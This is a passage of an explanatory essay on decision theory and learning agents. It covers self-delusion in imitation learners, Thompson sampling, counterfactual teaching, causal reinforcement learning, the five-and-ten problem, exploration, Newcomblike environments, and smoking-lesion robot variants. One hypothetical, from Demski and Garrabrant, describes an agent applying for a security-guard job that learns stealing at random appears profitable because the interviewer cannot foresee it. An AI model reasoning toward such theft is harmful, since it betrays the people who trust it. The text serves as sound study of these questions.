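Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion can't occur if nothing relevant is hidden from the agent, and that it does little harm if the agent's observations soon reveal what the expert knew. It does the most harm when the observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect better ones.

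### Acting over many rounds

In a single round, self-delusion gives the learner false hopes but doesn't change which box it opens. Over many rounds it also affects what the learner does, because each action shifts the beliefs that produce the next one. For this case Ortega and colleagues have the agent draw its next action from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

To compute this, the agent starts with its prior over θ and multiplies it by the likelihood of each observation given the actions that came before it, leaving out the likelihoods of the actions themselves. It then averages what the expert would do under each value of θ, weighted by the resulting posterior.

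They tried the rule on a five-armed bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator knows all these figures but not which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a probability of 20%. From the figures we can work out how confident it is in an arm after pulling it once:

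| | Confidence after a win | Confidence after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on its own pull | 82% | 33% |
| Intervening on its own pull | 43% | 8% |

After pulling an arm and losing, the conditioning imitator assigns a higher probability to that arm being the best, because it treats its own pull as if an expert had made it. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best than if it is not. This outweighs the evidence from the loss, which is only three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one.

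The published runs, three for each method, each lasted 20 rounds. Two of the three conditioning imitators settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled the same bad arm in 19 rounds and won five times. All three intervening imitators tried several arms and were mostly pulling the best one by the end. Six short runs illustrate the difference more than they measure it, but the arithmetic explains these results.

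Ortega and Braun had found the same pattern in a simpler simulation with two possible worlds. The agent suited to one world outputs 1s with 90% probability, and the agent suited to the other outputs 0s with the same probability. Observations in each world favour the same symbol as the agent's outputs, but only by 60% to 40%. A learner unsure which world it is in mixes the two agents' behaviour. If it conditions on its outputs, each one multiplies the odds between the worlds by 9, while each observation multiplies them by only 1.5, so it would take six observations in a row to outweigh one output. The learner that conditioned on its outputs settled within about 25 steps, but sometimes on the wrong world. The learner that treated its outputs as interventions always found the right world, though it took roughly ten times as long.

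### Why the rule amounts to Thompson sampling

The agent can follow this rule without computing the average over hypotheses. It draws one hypothesis at random, with the posterior probabilities as the odds, and then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. The probability of each action comes out the same, because

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

where P(θ) now stands for the agent's current beliefs, and the sum runs over the hypotheses. This procedure is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for bandit problems. People usually present it as a rule of thumb that works well, but Ortega and colleagues derive it from the decision to imitate an expert while treating past actions as interventions. The agent explores because it is unsure. As evidence accumulates, it draws the true hypothesis more and more often, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's.

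The smoking example shows how this differs from maximising expected utility. After reading about the ten people in the coin-toss trial, the agent gave the lesion hypothesis a probability of 84% and the direct hypothesis 16%. Smoking is the best act if the lesion hypothesis is true, and abstaining is best if the direct hypothesis is. A CDT agent with these beliefs always smokes, because smoking has an expected utility of about −16 and abstaining about −20. A Thompson sampler smokes with a probability of 84%. If it smokes and treats that as an intervention, its beliefs don't change. If it instead conditions on having smoked, it becomes certain of the lesion hypothesis, because only an agent acting on that hypothesis would have smoked.

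The proposal therefore makes two recommendations. An agent should not update its beliefs on its own actions, and it should choose what to do by sampling a hypothesis and acting on it. A CDT agent could adopt the first without the second. Ortega and Braun's rule keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of an agent built for the true world. Their longer paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), acknowledges that this differs from the usual problem of finding the plan with the highest expected utility. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) adds that the agent should try to predict observations as effects of its actions, but not the actions themselves.

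Engineers who design controllers rarely run into self-delusion because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, they usually leave the agent out of the probabilistic model and treat each action as a setting that selects a distribution over outcomes. They then have no P(a | θ) to multiply in by mistake. The problem arises when one model predicts both actions and observations. Sequence models, such as language models, do this because they predict each item in a series from the items before it. When a language model writes part of a conversation, it conditions on its own earlier words in the same way as it conditions on the user's.

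### Training a model to follow the rule

An agent with an explicit list of hypotheses can leave out the factor P(a | θ). A neural network has no such list, so Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that should have the same effect.

At the start of each training run, a program draws the hidden fact θ and shows it to an expert but not to the agent. To act, the agent gives a probability to each action the expert might take and draws its own action from those probabilities. The agent's action goes into the history. The expert then reveals what he would have done at that point, and the agent receives a larger penalty the less probable it thought the expert's action was. This is called counterfactual teaching, since the agent learns from an action that nobody took. The agent also predicts observations and receives a penalty, but this is called factual teaching because it learns from what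 actually happened.

Suppose the agent has to say twice which of two boxes holds a prize before either is opened. In the expert's records the two answers always agree, so a model trained on them becomes certain of its second answer after guessing the first. Under counterfactual teaching, the agent names box 1, and the expert then says what he would answer next. He says box 1 in half of the training runs and box 2 in the other half, because the agent's guess had nothing to do with where the prize was. The agent minimizes its average penalty by assigning each box a probability of 1/2, which is the correct answer for an agent that intervened.

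Ortega and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the network is flexible enough and training reaches the minimum penalty, its predictions match those of an agent that intervenes on all its past actions and conditions on all its observations. The proof also requires that the penalty not influence which actions the agent draws during training, because otherwise the agent could learn to pick actions that make its later predictions easier.

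The method requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available to comment on whatever situation the agent gets into. The model also has to learn to treat each word in two ways, depending on who wrote it, because either party in a conversation might produce any given word. A sequence of three binary symbols therefore has 64 possible histories instead of 8, once the history includes who wrote each symbol.

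If the designers have only recordings of the expert, they can't use the method. Once the agent does something the expert didn't do, the rest of the recording no longer applies. They can't switch to another recording that begins with the agent's action, because the hidden fact may have been different there. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues leave it as an open problem. One way round it is to let the agent see how its own actions turn out. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) retrained a small model on its own attempts to open a padlock, without an expert, and cut their measure of its delusion from 1.39 to 0.18.

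### A universal learner built on the rule

The learners so far chose among a few hand-written hypotheses. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies the same rule to a much larger set. It builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives every computable hypothesis some prior weight, and more to those with shorter programs. In Ortega's version, each hypothesis is a program that generates a whole history of interaction, both the actions and the world's responses, but the agent updates its weights only on the responses. Ortega describes this as the Bayesian counterpart of CDT's position on choice.

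The rule creates a problem here when two programs make the same predictions about how the world responds to every action but different predictions about which action comes next. The agent can't learn which program is right from its own actions, because it doesn't count them as evidence, or from the world's responses, because both programs predict them equally well. It might predict the world perfectly and still not know what to do. Earlier versions avoided this by attaching a policy to each hypothesis about the world, usually the best policy for some stated goal.

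Ortega instead has the agent learn from demonstrations. At certain points in the history, a coin toss decides whether the world or the agent supplies the next action. If the world supplies it, the agent observes the action and can learn from it. If the agent supplies it, the agent draws the action from the same prediction it would have made as an observer. The agent must not know the result of the toss in advance.

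The main theorem limits how far the agent's choices can depart from what the world would have done in its place. Let w be the prior weight of the program that describes the true world, and suppose that the odds of the coin choosing the agent never exceed r to 1. Then the total expected divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), added up over all the agent's turns, is at most

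r × (−ln w)

If the world's program is 100 bits long, its weight could be 2 to the power of −100. With a fair coin, the bound is then about 69. If there is always exactly one right action, the agent would make at most about 69 mistakes on average over an unlimited number of turns.

The theorem depends heavily on the coin. Ortega notes that the theorem can fail if the choice of who acts is related to what the demonstration would have been, or if the agent can tell the two situations apart beforehand. The first problem arises when a teacher demonstrates the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to the pupil. Like random assignment in a medical trial, the coin makes the cases the agent sees representative of those it has to handle. So the agent's huge hypothesis class doesn't protect it from confounding unless its data are also generated in a suitable way.

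The theorem also guarantees only that the agent's behavior will resemble the expert's. Suppose somebody moves the prize at random before every round of prize-or-frog, and only the expert knows where it is. An agent that opens each box half the time then matches the expert's frequencies but finds a frog in half the rounds. Ortega does not claim that the agent earns the most reward or that it is safe, and no computer could run the full version.

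### Is the correction causal?

An evidentialist can accept everything in the prize-or-frog calculation and deny that it says anything about causal decision theory. On this reply, the learner's mistake is a case of distribution shift, which means using a model in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. In the records, the person opening the box always knew where the prize was. The learner doesn't know, so the records' link between the choice and the prize doesn't apply to it. With U for the payoff, the records imply

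P(θ, U | a) = P(θ | a) × P(U | a, θ)

and the learner should use a new distribution in which its choice is independent of the prize:

P′(θ, U | a) = P(θ) × P(U | a, θ)

The new formula gives a 1/2 chance of a prize without using a do-operator. An agent that maximises expected utility under P′ is an EDT agent, and it makes the same choices as a CDT agent that uses the original distribution and the causal diagram. The reply treats prize-or-frog as an easy problem of the same kind as the smoking lesion and Pearl's example of patients who avoid the doctor.

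The same reply applies to counterfactual teaching. The model will have to continue histories that contain its own actions, so its trainers include such histories in its training, and an expert supplies the right continuation. One can recommend this method to anyone who trains a predictor, whatever their view of causation.

Ortega and colleagues insist that the agent needs to know the causal structure, and a variation on their example supports them. Suppose the player's choice determines where the prize is, because someone waits to see which box the player will choose and then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same as before, with the prize always in the chosen box. But the learner can now count on a prize whichever box it picks, so replacing P(θ | a) with P(θ) would be wrong. The do-operator gives the right answer in both versions, but only if someone supplies the right causal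 diagram.

The evidentialist also has to know which version of the problem she is in. She can call this a belief about probabilities, that the learner's choice will be independent of the prize in one version and not in the other, but she couldn't have learned it from the records. She also has to assume that P(U | a, θ) stays the same when the expert leaves, and to know its value in cases that the records don't contain, since the expert never opened the wrong box. The causal theorist needs exactly the same information, so in this problem the two sides differ in how they describe it.

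The two approaches lead to different choices when a non-causal correlation persists after training. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted on its prediction of the agent's choice, and the prediction matches the choice however the agent makes it. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention ignores this correlation and takes both boxes, while an agent that drops only the correlations that no longer hold for it keeps this one and takes one box. Prize-or-frog can't show which approach is right, because both drop the same correlation there.

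The general form of the rule also assumes that the agent remembers everything that guided its actions. A woman who finds herself carrying an umbrella on a dry morning may reasonably infer that she heard a forecast of rain and has forgotten it. Her action is good evidence about the weather, but a rule against learning from one's own actions would make her ignore that evidence. In the formula, P(a | θ) cancels only if the agent was equally likely to take action a whatever the hidden fact θ was.

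The designers of the learner that picks a box with a random number generator know that nothing connects the generator to the prize. An agent that has to work this out for itself would need evidence about what causes its actions. Neither the intervention rule nor the distribution-shift reply explains how the agent would learn which dependence to drop.

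## The view that learning from one's own trials is enough

An agent could also find out what its actions do by trying them. If the prize-or-frog learner opens a thousand boxes, it finds a prize in about half of them and learns to expect a prize half the time, without a causal diagram. Reinforcement learning programs learn this way. Schulte and Poupart argue that these programs need no separate causal rule to compare their options, because the conditional probabilities they learn from their own trials are already causal.

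### Time order and what the actor saw

People who hold this view start with the order of events. Illness comes before the visit to the doctor, but someone who ignores the order may think the visit caused the illness. A learner's records show that each reward comes after the action, so the reward cannot have caused the action. The remaining risk is a confounder that causes both the action and the reward, as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and the storm that follows.

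Schulte and Poupart's lemma states that confounders do no harm if the learner observes every direct cause of the action. They therefore ask whether the learner sees everything the acting agent observed when choosing its actions, a condition they call observation-equivalence. An agent that learns online meets this condition because it is the one acting, so it can record whatever it saw that led it to act, along with the result.

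Many learning programs choose some of their actions at random, which makes the random number generator an unobserved cause of those actions. This is harmless as long as the generator affects nothing else. The argument also covers programs that store old experience and learn from it later. Earlier versions of the program may have followed different policies, but they chose actions based on the same kinds of observation. The store must keep those observations, however, or the program, like the woman who forgot the weather forecast, can't account for what influenced its earlier actions.

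The argument also requires that nothing unobserved influences the agent's choices, which is more plausible for a computer program than for a person.

### Learning from somebody else's record

An agent that learns offline can still meet the condition if it sees what the original actor saw. Schulte and Poupart's example is AlphaGo, a program that began by studying games between Go masters. Nothing on a Go board is hidden, so the program saw the same position as the player who moved and could learn correctly how a move changes the board. How a move affects who wins is harder to learn from these games, because stronger players choose different moves and also play the rest of the game better.

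A learner can be misled when it sees less than the actor did. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Schulte and Poupart give the example of a hockey coach who can't see which players are healthy. He learns from a rival team that scores with half its shots from close to the goal. When he tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close, they score with only a quarter of theirs, and he wrongly concludes that they are worse players.

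The error carries over into longer plans. Suppose the coach wants to know how often an attack will end in a goal if his players shoot half the time when they are close. In Schulte and Poupart's example, a team that shoots gives up the puck, and a team that holds back has a 1/2 chance of staying close. Let V be the chance of a goal. Using the rival team's success rate, he calculates

V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/3.

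With the success rate his own players will have, the answer is half as large:

V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/6.

Watching more games wouldn't help him. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for any model of a partly hidden environment, another model predicts the same observed frequencies at every step but different results for interventions.

The published version of the paper, Schulte and Poupart (2025), *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, turns the condition into a practical test of whether the learner could carry out the policy that produced the data. The coach could not follow the rule "shoot when close and healthy" using only the public match data. Similarly, a program that learned from drone footage that didn't show tail lights could not follow the rule "brake whenever the car in front shows its tail lights." The test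 is useful because a designer can often apply it by comparing the learner's inputs with those of the policy that produced the data, without knowing how the environment works.

### Questions that trials don't answer

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that agents without a causal model tend to learn spurious correlations, which then generalise badly. This is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's result, which concerns the agent's actions, not the other things it observes. Suppose weak goalkeepers in one league happen to wear red masks. A player who learns to shoot at red masks estimates her chances correctly there, and she would score just as often if someone ordered her to shoot at them. If she moves to a league where the masks have nothing to do with skill, her estimates will be wrong, even though she learned them entirely from her own shots.

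Schulte and Poupart themselves describe a different limit. An agent can learn from its own trials what will happen if it shoots, but it can't always learn what would have happened if it had shot, given the outcome it later saw. In their example, nobody can score against a healthy goalkeeper. A healthy player close to the goal passes, and her team scores a moment later, so the goalkeeper must have been injured. She would therefore certainly have scored if she had shot, although her chance was only 1/2 given what she knew at the time. To work this out, the agent has to use the outcome to update its beliefs about the hidden facts, change the action, and then predict the result from the updated beliefs.

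Conditional probabilities are not enough to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose a footballer scores half the penalties she shoots to the left and half those she shoots to the right. The goalkeeper may be picking a side at random in advance and saving everything that goes there, or he may be reacting to the ball and saving half the shots on either side. Her scoring record fits both explanations. After he saves a shot to the left, she may wonder whether a shot to the right would have gone in. It certainly would have if he picked a side in advance, but it had only a 1/2 chance if he reacted.

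She doesn't need the answer to choose where to shoot, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Schulte and Poupart report that some researchers nonetheless use such hindsight to speed up learning by generating imaginary experiences from real ones.

### The ten-dollar bill that nobody takes

Trials give no information about an option the agent never tries. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose the agent believes it would get $5 by taking the five and $0 by taking the ten. It takes the five and receives $5, as expected. It does the same in every later round, so it never sees anything that contradicts its belief about the ten.

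An agent could acquire such an odd belief if it is certain that it will take the five. E[U | ten] is then undefined, just as the chance of a goal after a pass is undefined for a player who always shoots. The agent's probabilities are therefore consistent with any value for the ten, including 0.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that relies on proof can even reason its way to the mistake. The agent knows its own program and the payoffs. It tries to prove a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x is greater than y. If it succeeds, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

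Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent finds it and takes the five. The first half of P is true because the five pays 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove "if this is provable, it is true" is itself provable. P is therefore provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five.

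The same thing can happen to an agent that learns. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an idealised reasoner whose probabilities are prices in a market, where traders bet on statements, gaining influence when they bet well and losing it when they bet badly. A trader with most of the money bets that the agent will get 0 if it takes the ten, and the bet is void if the agent doesn't take it. Seeing the prices, the agent takes the five. The trader gets its money back and makes the same bet in the next round, so its prediction is never tested.

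An agent that is unsure what the ten pays may try it to find out. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the ten pays 10 and a 60% chance that it pays 0. If it has only one choice to make, it prefers the five, which pays 5, to the ten, which pays 4 on average. If it has two choices, taking the five twice yields 10. Trying the ten first yields 4 on average, and the agent can then take whichever bill proved better, which yields another 7 on average. The total is 11, so it tries the ten. But an agent that is certain the ten pays nothing, or fears that taking it would be disastrous, has no such reason to try it.

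### What exploration repairs and what it costs

An agent that explores at random will sometimes try the ten, whatever it believes. Suppose it ignores its estimates and picks a bill at random in 1% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, those random picks will include the ten about five times. If the agent estimates each bill's value by averaging what it has received from taking it, the first of those trials corrects the mistake, and the agent normally takes the ten from then on.

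Slight uncertainty about its own action isn't enough for an agent, because the reason it might act unusually also matters. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the best action, its circuits have probably been damaged, so that action may look worse to it than the poor one. This is the same problem as the smoking lesion, with the cosmic rays as the confounder. Choosing with a random number generator avoids it for the same reason that assigning treatments by coin toss does in a medical trial.

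The agent must also be unable to predict when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. For example, it might conclude that taking the ten yields 10 when it is exploring and 0 when it isn't. They suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

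In the five-and-ten problem, exploration makes the agent above keep taking the five in 0.5% of rounds, which lowers its average only from 10 to 9.975. But for an agent that makes many decisions, some of them dangerous, even a small chance of a random action can be ruinous. One remedy is to explore less over time. If the agent explores with probability 1/n in round n, it explores about 7 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 times in the first million, and it never stops altogether. This reduces the average loss from exploration, but a single exploratory action can still be fatal.

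*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) replaces random exploration with a more selective requirement. Each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the reward for taking them. The agent must test every hypothesis in its class infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 10 for taking the ten-dollar bill would pass. The agent still has to act on a hypothesis to test it, so hypotheses that recommend dangerous actions remain a problem.

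Exploration can also give the wrong answer, since doing something once at random may not have the same consequences as doing it regularly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. If the agent steals only when it draws a certain random number, the interviewer may be unable to foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a rare random event. Stealing then appears profitable in the agent's trials, even though an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

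### When the world responds to the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study this problem in general. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and the results favour careful driving. But if many such cars drive carefully every day, other drivers learn that they can safely cut in front of them. Trips take longer than they did on careful days in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

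In their model, rewards and later situations can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They consider value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the expected reward for each action in each situation and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 if full and the transparent box always adds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not its individual choices, and fills the opaque box with the same probability with which the agent takes one box. The average rewards are:

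| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always taking one box is the best policy. But in every row, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best available to an agent that follows that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that in the long run its estimates become accurate and it almost always acts on them. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that settles earns 5 when it could have earned 10. If the learner stops exploring, it can also settle on taking one box, because it no longer finds out that taking both would pay more. It then earns 10, although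 the same kind of ignorance lost it money in the five-and-ten problem.

The theorem applies only to learners that settle, and we can work out from the same payoffs that some don't. Consider a learner that averages all its past rewards for each action, has taken one box for a long time, and tries both boxes in 1% of rounds. The first try pays 15, so it switches to both. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, so each round pays 5, and after about two rounds the average for both has fallen below 10. The learner then goes back to one box until a later try raises that average above 10 again. It takes one box in about 98% of rounds overall, because its average for both boxes mixes rewards from two different policies.

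A learner that starts by choosing at random and changes its policy gradually ends up taking both boxes. Its average reward for taking one box starts at 5 and falls, while its average for taking both starts at 10 and never falls below 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that in some environments learners cannot settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death predicts the traveller's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find him. The traveller's only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that always takes the action it rates highest, except when it explores, never follows that policy, so it can't settle.

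A softmax learner has a better chance, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimate. In a variant where Death is less harmful in Aleppo, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found it in simulations if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which an even mix is the only ratifiable policy and learning drives a softmax learner away from it. They prove that such a learner almost surely never settles.

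Something similar seems to happen in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In simulations, learners that mostly took the action they rated highest kept switching between the three moves, in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues believe the switching never stops but have not proved it.

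### Whether such learners follow EDT or CDT

A value-based learner looks like an EDT agent. It has no causal diagram, and it judges an action by the rewards that have followed it. With π for its policy, its estimates approach

E[U | a, π]

if the policy settles and it keeps trying every action. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomblike problems, and does whatever has led to high rewards before, chooses as EDT recommends.

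Yet in the model of Bell and colleagues, a learner that settles takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee its random choices. Given π, an exploratory choice therefore carries no information about what is in the opaque box, and

E[U | a, π] = E[U | do(a), π].

Here the policy has the same role as an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires in Eells's account. It screens off the action from the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes, as Eells recommended.

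*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives another example, in which the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets a large bonus if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor has no more information than the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose the bonus is 100 times the probability the predictor gives to the agent taking the five. An agent that always took the five would get 105. But when the agent explores by taking the ten, it gets 5 more than it would have got by taking the five in that round, because the prediction is the same either way. The agent therefore learns to take the ten, and gets little more than 10.

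Exploration pushes learners towards CDT only if the random choices are independent of the prediction. If the predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem is just as accurate when the agent explores, the agent's average payoffs approach the values that EDT gives the two choices, and the agent learns to take one box. Schulte and Poupart's argument doesn't apply, because the random number generator now affects more than the agent's action. Something the agent can't see, perhaps the generator's starting number, affects both its choice and the prediction. The agent's conditional probabilities therefore no longer match the causal effects of its choices, and a CDT agent with a correct causal diagram would still take both boxes.

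The same split appears when two copies of a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the copies share their random numbers, they always do the same thing, so each gets 2 when it stays silent and 1 when it confesses, and both learn to stay silent. If they explore independently while mostly staying silent, a copy that confesses while exploring usually gets 3. Both then learn to confess, and each ends up with 1.

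Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, argues that learning should make the expectations of causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) agree. Suppose an agent calls heads or tails against an opponent who sees the call first and always beats it, so the agent gets 0 every time. A CDT agent might still believe that the other call would have won 1. If it can't predict its own call, it expects 1/2 from each, and so turns down a sure 1/4 for not playing. Demski holds that a learning agent should not keep expectations that experience could systematically correct. But he concedes that experience can correct them only for actions the agent keeps taking. CDT and EDT agents may therefore still choose different actions in the long run, each with accurate expectations for the action it takes and untested ones for the other.

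Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent whose overseer calculates how good each action was and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent's behaviour then depends on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. If the overseer uses causal decision theory to score the choice in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the boxes, taking both boxes scores higher, so a learner that repeats what has earned reward will take both.

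To account for how others react to a learner's policy, designers can have it estimate a value for each whole policy instead of each action. It then compares the values in the right-hand column of the table, where taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 5. Bell and colleagues think this in principle avoids the failures they found, but they leave open how practical it is. The learner has to follow a policy long enough for others to respond to it, which a few random actions cannot achieve.

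## Can an agent be moved by causes it cannot observe?

Conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same result when the agent observes every direct cause of that action. EDT and CDT can therefore recommend different choices only if something the agent doesn't observe influences its action.

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski considers an argument for CDT. An ideal agent could condition on everything that feeds into its decision, so it would need no causal rule. A real agent can't, and CDT compensates by ignoring the correlations that the missing information would have screened off. The argument needs an example in which a hidden influence causes a competent EDT agent to make a mistake. The standard smoking lesion problem isn't one, because if everyone follows EDT, the lesion doesn't influence their choices.

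### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski's solution is to hide the agent's own preferences from it. Unlike the lesion, hidden preferences still affect what any agent chooses, however strictly it follows EDT.

Each robot has two parts. One holds its beliefs about the world, and the other combines those beliefs with the robot's preferences to calculate the value of each action. The first part has no information about the preferences and can't observe the second part's calculations, which rules out the tickle defence. The robot therefore acts on its preferences without knowing what they are.

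Half of the robots love smoking and value it at +10. The others value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. Destruction is worth −100 to every robot. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys exactly those robots, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

An EDT smoke-lover computes

smoke: 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke)
abstain: −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain)

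Suppose every robot does the opposite of what it decided 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers always decided to smoke and the others never did, 99% of smokers would be smoke-lovers, compared with 1% of abstainers. Smoking would be worth −89 and abstaining −1, so a smoke-lover would abstain. But if smoke-lovers smoked only by accident, half of the smokers and half of the abstainers would be smoke-lovers. Smoking would be worth −40 and abstaining −50, so a smoke-lover would smoke. The robots settle between these extremes, where smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times as often as the others, 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, and both actions are worth about −50.

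So the smoke-lovers abstain more than 98% of the time, and the hunter destroys them anyway. A CDT smoke-lover uses a probability of 50% for both actions, calculates an expected payoff of −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, and smokes. The hunter destroys it too, but it ends up with −90 instead of −100.

The size of the error depends on the mix of robots. A commenter worked out the equilibrium for other proportions and checked it by simulation. If 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of them smoke, because even a robot that abstains has a 90% chance of meeting the hunter.

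Demski's updateless standpoint doesn't help, because the robot has no evidence about its preferences to set aside, and those preferences already influence which policy it picks. Another commenter suggested that all the robots might choose in advance to become CDT agents. Demski answered that a robot that dislikes smoking would refuse, because as far as it knows, its CDT successor might love smoking.

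### A variant that CDT gets wrong

In the discussion under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, the decision theorist Johannes Treutlein replied that the same kind of ignorance can make CDT fail. Treutlein's version keeps the hunter and the two kinds of robot, but the robots are indifferent to being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover +10 and then an illness worth −100, unless the hunter destroys it before it falls ill. For the other robots, smoking is worth −100 whether or not the hunter destroys them. Abstaining is worth 0 to all the robots.

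A CDT smoke-lover computes

smoke: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40
abstain: 0

and abstains. Yet the hunter is certain to destroy it, so smoking would have given it 10. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that robots of the other kind never have a reason to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, so smoking is worth about 10. It smokes, and it is right to.

EDT's success here depends on where the robots start. With these pay-offs, smoking beats abstaining only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. If all the robots began by abstaining and smoked only by random accident, half of the smokers would be smoke-lovers. An EDT smoke-lover would then also value smoking at −40 and keep abstaining.

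One commenter defended CDT's answer by retelling the problem as a story. A magic sword helps good people do heroic deeds, worth +10, and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. People don't know whether they are good or evil themselves. The commenter argued that if most people are evil, a person should leave the sword alone, even if she is in fact good. She might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good, but then she would be using evidence that the problem assumes she doesn't have. This seems right for someone who has only the population figures, but it is less convincing for someone who also knows what she is about to do. If evil people never reach for the sword, her reaching for it is as informative as the glow.

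Treutlein thinks the problem is how the robots calculate value, not their decision theory. A smoke-lover assigns some probability to being the other kind of robot, but it values that possibility using a smoke-lover's preferences. If each robot instead valued each possibility using the preferences it would have in that case, both kinds would do the same calculation and act alike, so nobody could infer a robot's kind from its action. In Demski's original problem, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, under both EDT and CDT. All the robots would therefore smoke under either theory, even those that dislike smoking.

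### The forgetful fan

Demski later described a more ordinary case. A football fan can never remember which team is her favourite, but she knows that when she buys a team's mug, she nearly always picks the right one on impulse. She would love to own the right mug and hate to own a wrong one.

To put numbers on this, suppose there are four teams, her impulse is right 90% of the time, the right mug is worth +10 and a wrong one −10. For any mug, EDT and CDT give

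EDT: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8
CDT: 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5

An EDT fan buys a mug, but a CDT fan doesn't. The CDT fan's favourite team is an unobserved cause of her choice, so CDT cuts the arrow between them. This rightly stops her from thinking she can change her favourite team by picking a different mug, but it also discards the evidence her choice gives about which team she already likes.

As with the smoking lesion, one can object that a fan who follows a decision theory doesn't buy on impulse. Demski answers by supposing that she calculates as the theory requires, then adds a tiny bonus to the value of her favourite team's mug without noticing. The mugs are otherwise tied, so the bonus decides which one an EDT fan buys, and her choice is good evidence of which team she favours.

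Demski then proposed a rule that combines the two theories. It borrows from the idea of a correlated equilibrium in game theory, where an adviser tells each player what to do and no player gains by disobeying. An agent may choose an action a* if

E[U | a*, do(a*)] ≥ E[U | a*, do(b)]

for every other option b. She first treats the fact that she will choose a* as evidence. Then she holds those beliefs fixed and compares her options as interventions. If the fan learns that she will choose the blue mug, she becomes 90% sure that blue is her team. Buying the blue mug is then worth 8, buying any other about −9.3, and buying nothing 0, so the blue mug passes.

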